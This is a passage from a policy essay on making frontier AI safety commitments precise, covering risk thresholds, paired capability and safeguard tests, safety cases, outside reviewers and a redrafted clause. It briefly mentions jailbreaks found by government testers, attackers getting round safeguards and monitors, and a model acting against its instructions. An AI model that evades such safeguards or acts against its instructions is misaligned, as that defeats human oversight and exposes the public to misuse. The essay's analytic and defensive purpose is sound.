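A company that wanted to pass could choose 30 attempts, a 0.05% chance of success and a 5% miss rate. All three figures are well inside their ranges, and their product is 0.00075, just under the limit. This is false precision, because the result is more exact than the evidence behind it. Someone who saw only "0.00075" would not know that the evidence was also consistent with two attacks a year.

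The limit of 0.001 can be exact without being falsely precise, even when nobody can measure the risk well, because it is a decision about how much risk to accept. The estimate of the risk is a claim about the world, so it should be no more exact than the evidence for it.

Later work has mostly confirmed that the estimates are the weak point. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare disasters may span a very broad range. They suggest that developers compare either the mean or the upper end of the range with the threshold, and recommend a larger study if the range overlaps the threshold. A larger study would help estimate the success rate in the example, but no laboratory trial can show how many people will attempt an attack.

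*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, identifies two reasons why an estimate may be too low. First, analysts include only the scenarios they have thought of, so many estimates are lower bounds, but a safety limit needs an upper bound. Second, most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. In the example, more people might try if success became more likely, so the high values would tend to occur together. Modelling these connections quickly becomes unmanageable because ten inputs form 45 pairs, and participants warned that extra detail could give "a false sense of accuracy".

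Rough numbers are still useful for comparing safeguards. A filter that misses 5% of attempts allows a quarter as many attacks as one that misses 20%, whatever the other two figures are. The company can therefore choose the better filter without knowing whether either is good enough.

### Pairing a test of danger with a test of safeguards

A company can turn the limit into two tests, one for the model's capability and one for its safeguards. Risk managers call the two measures a key risk indicator and a key control indicator.

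In the example, the company might assume 1,000 attempts a year, the top of its range. To keep expected attacks at or below 0.001, the chance of success multiplied by the miss rate must be no more than one in a million. If tests suggest a 0.1% chance of success, the safeguards may miss at most 0.1% of attempts, and if tests suggest 1%, the limit falls to 0.01%. The company therefore knows how effective its safeguards must be as soon as it has the test result. This also keeps the capability trigger separate from the ceiling on residual risk, which removes the curable ambiguity in the Seoul text.

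The uncertainty is now in the assumed number of attempts and in the link between a test score and what a real attacker could do. Companies often leave that link out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Microsoft 10% on this point because its framework accepts that capability levels and safeguards together should make risk acceptable, but does not use a risk model to show that they would. *International AI Safety Report 2025* finds that many frameworks do not explicitly connect capabilities with their possible real-world effects.

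METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt, sets a fairly exact threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. But the template warns that its suggested safeguards might not be sufficient for the risks it pairs them with.

A company could keep its model below that threshold by choosing unusually hard tasks or putting little effort into drawing out the model's abilities. It could also test its safeguards only against attacks it already knows how to stop. Paired tests therefore work best when someone else chooses the tasks and the attackers.

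### Naming the comparison

A phrase such as "significantly increases the risk" needs a baseline. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, because it can be hard to tell from a percentage how much risk is added. A 5% increase on a yearly risk of 1 in 100 adds 1 in 2,000, but a 5% increase on a risk of 1 in a million adds only 1 in 20 million.

The drafter must also choose what to compare the model with. European transport regulators sometimes require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. That works for railways, which are already fairly safe, but if an AI company compares its model with competitors' products, those products may themselves be dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues call the result a "boiling frog" problem, in which the total risk rises unnoticed.

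Raman and colleagues therefore advise against comparing a model only with other available models. They are strictest about models that anyone can download, because a company can't take these back if the comparison proves mistaken. They think a company should not justify releasing one such model by pointing to the danger of the last one it released.

A baseline with a fixed date prevents this drift but becomes harder to use over time. As more people work with AI, researchers will find fewer attacks that were carried out without it, and they may have to recruit volunteers for a comparison group. Even then, a volunteer's ordinary search engine might supply AI-written answers. A company can also choose a baseline that makes its model look harmless, for example by comparing novices who use the model with novices who have an expert tutor.

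### The Berkeley recommendations

Raman and colleagues, at a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley, make recommendations on eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and job losses. They want thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and err on the side of safety.

One way to make the terms more definite is to leave a safety margin. One proposal is to act when a risk is "substantial", before it becomes "severe". For a model that anyone can download, the threshold might be set halfway to the ability of a human expert. Some thresholds would also be applied as if the model had no safeguards, because attackers can often get round safeguards. The EU Code of Practice also requires a margin, to allow for weak testing, later improvements to the model and ways round its safeguards, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out.

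Raman and colleagues at Berkeley also recognise that a threshold can discourage good testing. If any detectable increase in capability counted as intolerable, a company would have a reason to run tests too crude to detect one. They therefore treat a small increase as a reason to investigate further rather than as a breach.

But their wording leaves the central judgement open. A model reaches their threshold for biological and similar weapons if it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet and technical manuals. They define "substantial" as "something greater than detectable", without saying how much greater. The size of a detectable difference also depends on how many people a study recruits. When they show how to make their thresholds more exact, they use the placeholders x% and y% and leave others to choose the figures.

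The recommendations are more specific about discrimination. A ratio of 0.8 to 1.2 between two groups' outcomes typically counts as a minimal disparity. An auditor can count loans granted or refused, but nobody has a comparable record of biological attacks. The recommendations are therefore most useful as instructions for choosing a threshold, and mostly replace "intolerable" with another vague word.

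Raman and colleagues also hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk. Under this rule, a company can't argue that a profitable or useful model deserves an exception. The rule also makes the choice of threshold more important, because benefits can be considered only below it.

### Fixed scales for probability and severity

A company that writes "unlikely" can print a probability range beside the word, which helped somewhat in the reading experiments. It can also give ranges for the size of a disaster. Raman and colleagues suggest steps such as 0–10 and 11–100 deaths.

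According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU Code lets companies express risk in words alone, such as "moderate", "critical", or "unlikely" with "high" impact. Unless companies publish the numerical ranges these words cover, two companies could give the same rating to risks that differ by a factor of a thousand.

A scale cannot make weak evidence stronger. The range in the worked example corresponds to a chance of an attack in a given year of between almost zero and about 86%. On the climate panel's scale, an accurate description would be "somewhere between very unlikely and likely". This is awkward to publish, but it reflects the uncertainty better than "unlikely" would.

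Companies can also exploit the width of a category. "Very unlikely" covers everything below 10% on that scale, so a company could truthfully use it for ten models that each have a 9% chance of causing a disaster. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 61%. A scale also needs a quantity to measure, such as a probability or a number of deaths, so it can't be applied to "adequate" until somebody decides what adequacy depends on.

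### Factor lists and decided examples

A drafter can list the factors that adequacy depends on without giving each one a weight. The list might include how often a safeguard fails, how many people a failure could harm, whether the company could reverse the release, and how good the tests were. The company then has to consider every factor, but it can still give any of them almost no weight.

Decided examples can partly show how a company weighs irreversible failures against reversible ones, without requiring it to invent a formula. In the earlier example, the choice was between a model on the company's own computers, with a filter that fails 2% of the time, and a downloadable model that fails 0.5% of the time. If the company publishes a decision that the first is adequate and the second is not, readers can infer that it treats an irreversible failure as more than four times as bad as a reversible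 one.

Paragraph II of the Seoul commitments already calls for examples, but only of intolerable risks, and extreme examples do little to show where the boundary lies. Examples near the boundary are more useful, and adding examples of accepted risks narrows the range of cases that remain in doubt.

METR's template uses real models to clarify its biological threshold, which covers a model that "significantly increases" a non-expert's chance of making a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. The examples are Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had all taken precautions because the models might have reached similar thresholds. A new model with similar scores on biological tests is presumed to have reached the threshold too, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise.

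This saves the company from arguing over what "significantly" means each time. But the three developers acted out of caution and had not established that their models had crossed the threshold, so the examples show when a model's safety becomes doubtful rather than when the model becomes dangerous.

The exception for later evidence also needs a standard. A company might cite the trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no clear benefit to novices but was too small to rule out a large one. A sensible rule would let a study overturn the presumption only if it was large enough to detect the effect in question. Otherwise companies would have a reason to commission small studies.

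### Safety cases and the burden of proof

In a safety case, a company starts with a claim, such as "a novice cannot use this model to make a biological weapon". It divides the claim into parts: few people can get past the filter, monitors will catch those who do before they learn enough, and thieves can't copy the model. It then gives evidence for each part. A reader who doubts the conclusion can see which part to challenge, which is much harder when the company only says that its safeguards are adequate.

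The structure does not determine who wins when the evidence is inconclusive. In the worked example, the company's range for the risk runs from 0.00001 to 2. A company that had to show that the risk was below 0.001 would fail, and so would a critic who had to show that it was above 0.001. Stating who bears the burden of proof therefore decides the case without better evidence or an exact boundary for "adequate".

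Raman and colleagues would place the burden of proof on developers, who choose to build the models and know most about them. Some safe models will then be delayed because nobody can prove they are safe. The drafter must also say how strong the proof has to be. A company that must exclude all reasonable doubt may never release anything, while the burden hardly matters if a plausible argument is enough.

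Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit AI. Engineers developed safety cases for mature systems, and the method is less valuable when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case can't rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, so even a well-written case may give false reassurance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* proposes using safety cases alongside risk models, which would supply estimates as evidence.

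The company also chooses which claims to make. It could write 200 careful pages about misuse by novices and say nothing about a model that acts against its instructions. One remedy is for a separate team to write the strongest case against release. This costs money, and the team will find little if the company controls what it can see.

### Reviewers, reasons and expiry dates

Outside review changes who applies a term without making the term more precise. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risks. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice, because setting the limit means judging what society should accept.

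Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce the first risk estimate and outsiders to challenge it. They agreed that an organisation should not audit an estimate it helped produce. The paper also suggests assigning evaluators at random, which would stop a company from hiring whichever reviewer had been most lenient. The public could see how an estimate works while only trusted technical bodies see the sensitive figures, which would protect secrets. Companies may also need some legal protection if they disclose a danger before fixing it.

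If reviewers publish their reasons, their decisions can gradually make the terms more definite, as precedents do in court. However, a reviewer who writes only "the safeguards were proportionate" gives later reviewers no reasoning to apply. A company can also weaken a review by asking a narrow question, such as whether staff followed the procedure, or by giving the reviewer only three days.

Expiry dates address a different problem, since a definition may remain in force after the facts it relied on have changed. Workshop participants generally thought that updates to a risk model should follow not only a calendar but also important events, such as a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, or evidence that an assumption was wrong. METR's template uses both, with a review at least once a year and another after any material change. The yearly review is a useful backstop because it is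 due even if a company could dispute whether a change was material.

Expiry also lets a company weaken its definition, perhaps just before releasing a model that would fail the old one. Two rules would make this harder. The new definition could apply only to models whose training starts after the company publishes it, and the company could be barred from releasing any covered model if the old definition lapses without a replacement.

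The options differ in how much they can achieve while the company remains the only judge, as it is under the Seoul commitments:

| Option | What it needs first | Useful if only the company decides? |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical risk limit | A rule for uncertain estimates | Partly: outsiders can dispute the limit but can't check the estimate |
| Paired tests | Evidence that links test scores to harm | Yes, if others can repeat the tests |
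| Stated baseline | A comparison group without newer tools | Yes |
| Berkeley thresholds | A figure for "substantial" | Partly |
| Fixed verbal scale | A quantity behind the word | Yes for "unlikely", no for "adequate" |
| Decided examples | Detailed cases near the boundary | Yes, if they include accepted risks |
| Safety case with a burden of proof | Someone who can reject it | Only a little |
| Outside review | Independence, access and time | No, by definition |
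| Expiry date | A default if nobody renews | Yes |

### A redrafted clause

Under paragraph II, each company is to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The text below shows how this could read when applied to biological weapons and combined with the decision rule in paragraph IV. The figures are placeholders, and italics mark the words that are still open to interpretation. The company's home government appoints "the reviewer", which has no financial interest in the company.

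1. A model is covered if it scores at least as well on the attached tests as any model on the attached list. If the result is in doubt, the model is covered.
2. The company will not release a covered model until outside testers, whom the reviewer chooses, have spent 1,000 hours attacking its safeguards. They must not have found a method that obtains *useful* answers to more than 1% of a set of dangerous requests.
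3. The company will give the reviewer a safety case and a range of *plausible* estimates for how many attacks a year, each killing more than 50 people, the model would add to the number expected with the tools available on 1 January 2022. If the upper end of the range is above 0.001, the company may release the model only if the reviewer finds the safety case *convincing*. The company bears the burden of proof.
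4. Within 30 days of the decision, the company and the reviewer will publish their reasons, omitting only details that would *significantly* help an attacker.
5. The tests, the list and the requests expire after 12 months, or earlier if the reviewer finds them *unreliable*. The company will release no further covered models until the reviewer has approved replacements.

"Release" means giving anyone outside the company access, except for testing. The clause leaves internal use to a separate rule.

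The testers decide which answers are "useful", following a written marking guide. The reviewer decides what is "plausible", "convincing" and "unreliable", and has the final say on what would "significantly" help an attacker. The company argues its case on each term but doesn't decide any of them. The home government should choose the figures of 50 deaths and 0.001 attacks, preferably after a public consultation, because choosing them means deciding what people should have to tolerate.

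The third rule follows Koessler and colleagues in letting a risk limit inform the decision without determining it. In the worked example, the high estimate of 2 would not block the model automatically, but the company could no longer approve its own release. "Convincing" is still vague, but unlike with "adequately mitigated", someone other than the company applies the term, after the safeguards have passed a test, and must publish reasons.

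One way to judge the clause is to apply it to a past decision. Suppose a similar clause had covered cyberattacks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The British government's testers had quickly found a jailbreak that worked on most of their test requests, so the model would have failed the second rule, as an outsider could have predicted from the clause's text.

But OpenAI's case rested partly on its monitoring, which the second rule doesn't take into account. If the monitoring was good enough, the rule would have delayed a safe model. A drafter could add an exception for "equivalent protection", but that term is also open to interpretation.

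The clause also depends on an official whom the Seoul commitments do not provide. Governments would have to create and fund the role and give the official access to secret information. The signatories are based in different countries, so their governments' reviewers might disagree about what is convincing, and companies would again face different standards.

### Three objections

One objection to using numbers is that companies will aim for the number and neglect what it was meant to measure. A company might train its filter on the dangerous requests in the second rule until the filter blocked those and little else. The reviewer could prevent this by keeping some requests secret and replacing them regularly.

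Deliberately low risk estimates are harder to prevent. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about the separate stages of a biological attack, such as obtaining the material and releasing it, so that no assessor can adjust their estimate to reach a convenient total. This makes manipulation harder, but assessors can more easily overlook connections between the stages. Vague words are also open to abuse, since a company can interpret "adequate" loosely without manipulating anything. A manipulated estimate at least leaves figures and assumptions that somebody can check later.

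Procedures can hide inaction, because a company can write a safety case, hold a review and publish its reasons without improving a poor filter. The second rule limits this by requiring a result. The third is more vulnerable, because a reviewer could find every safety case convincing, and a home government that wants its companies to win might prefer such a reviewer. Workshop participants raised a similar worry about modelling an AI risk body on the international climate panel, which reaches its conclusions by consensus and has faced pressure from governments that wanted lower estimates. Publishing the number of refusals would help a little, although a reviewer who never refuses might be receiving good applications.

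Examples go out of date quickly, and outdated examples of adequate safeguards are more dangerous than outdated examples of models that call for caution. METR's three models from 2025 will still have called for caution, but as technology improves, small and cheap models will match their scores, and the list will cover too many models to pick out the most dangerous ones. A filter that withstood every known attack in 2025 may fail against a method invented in 2027. If reviewers have time to update only one set of examples each year, they should update the safeguards.
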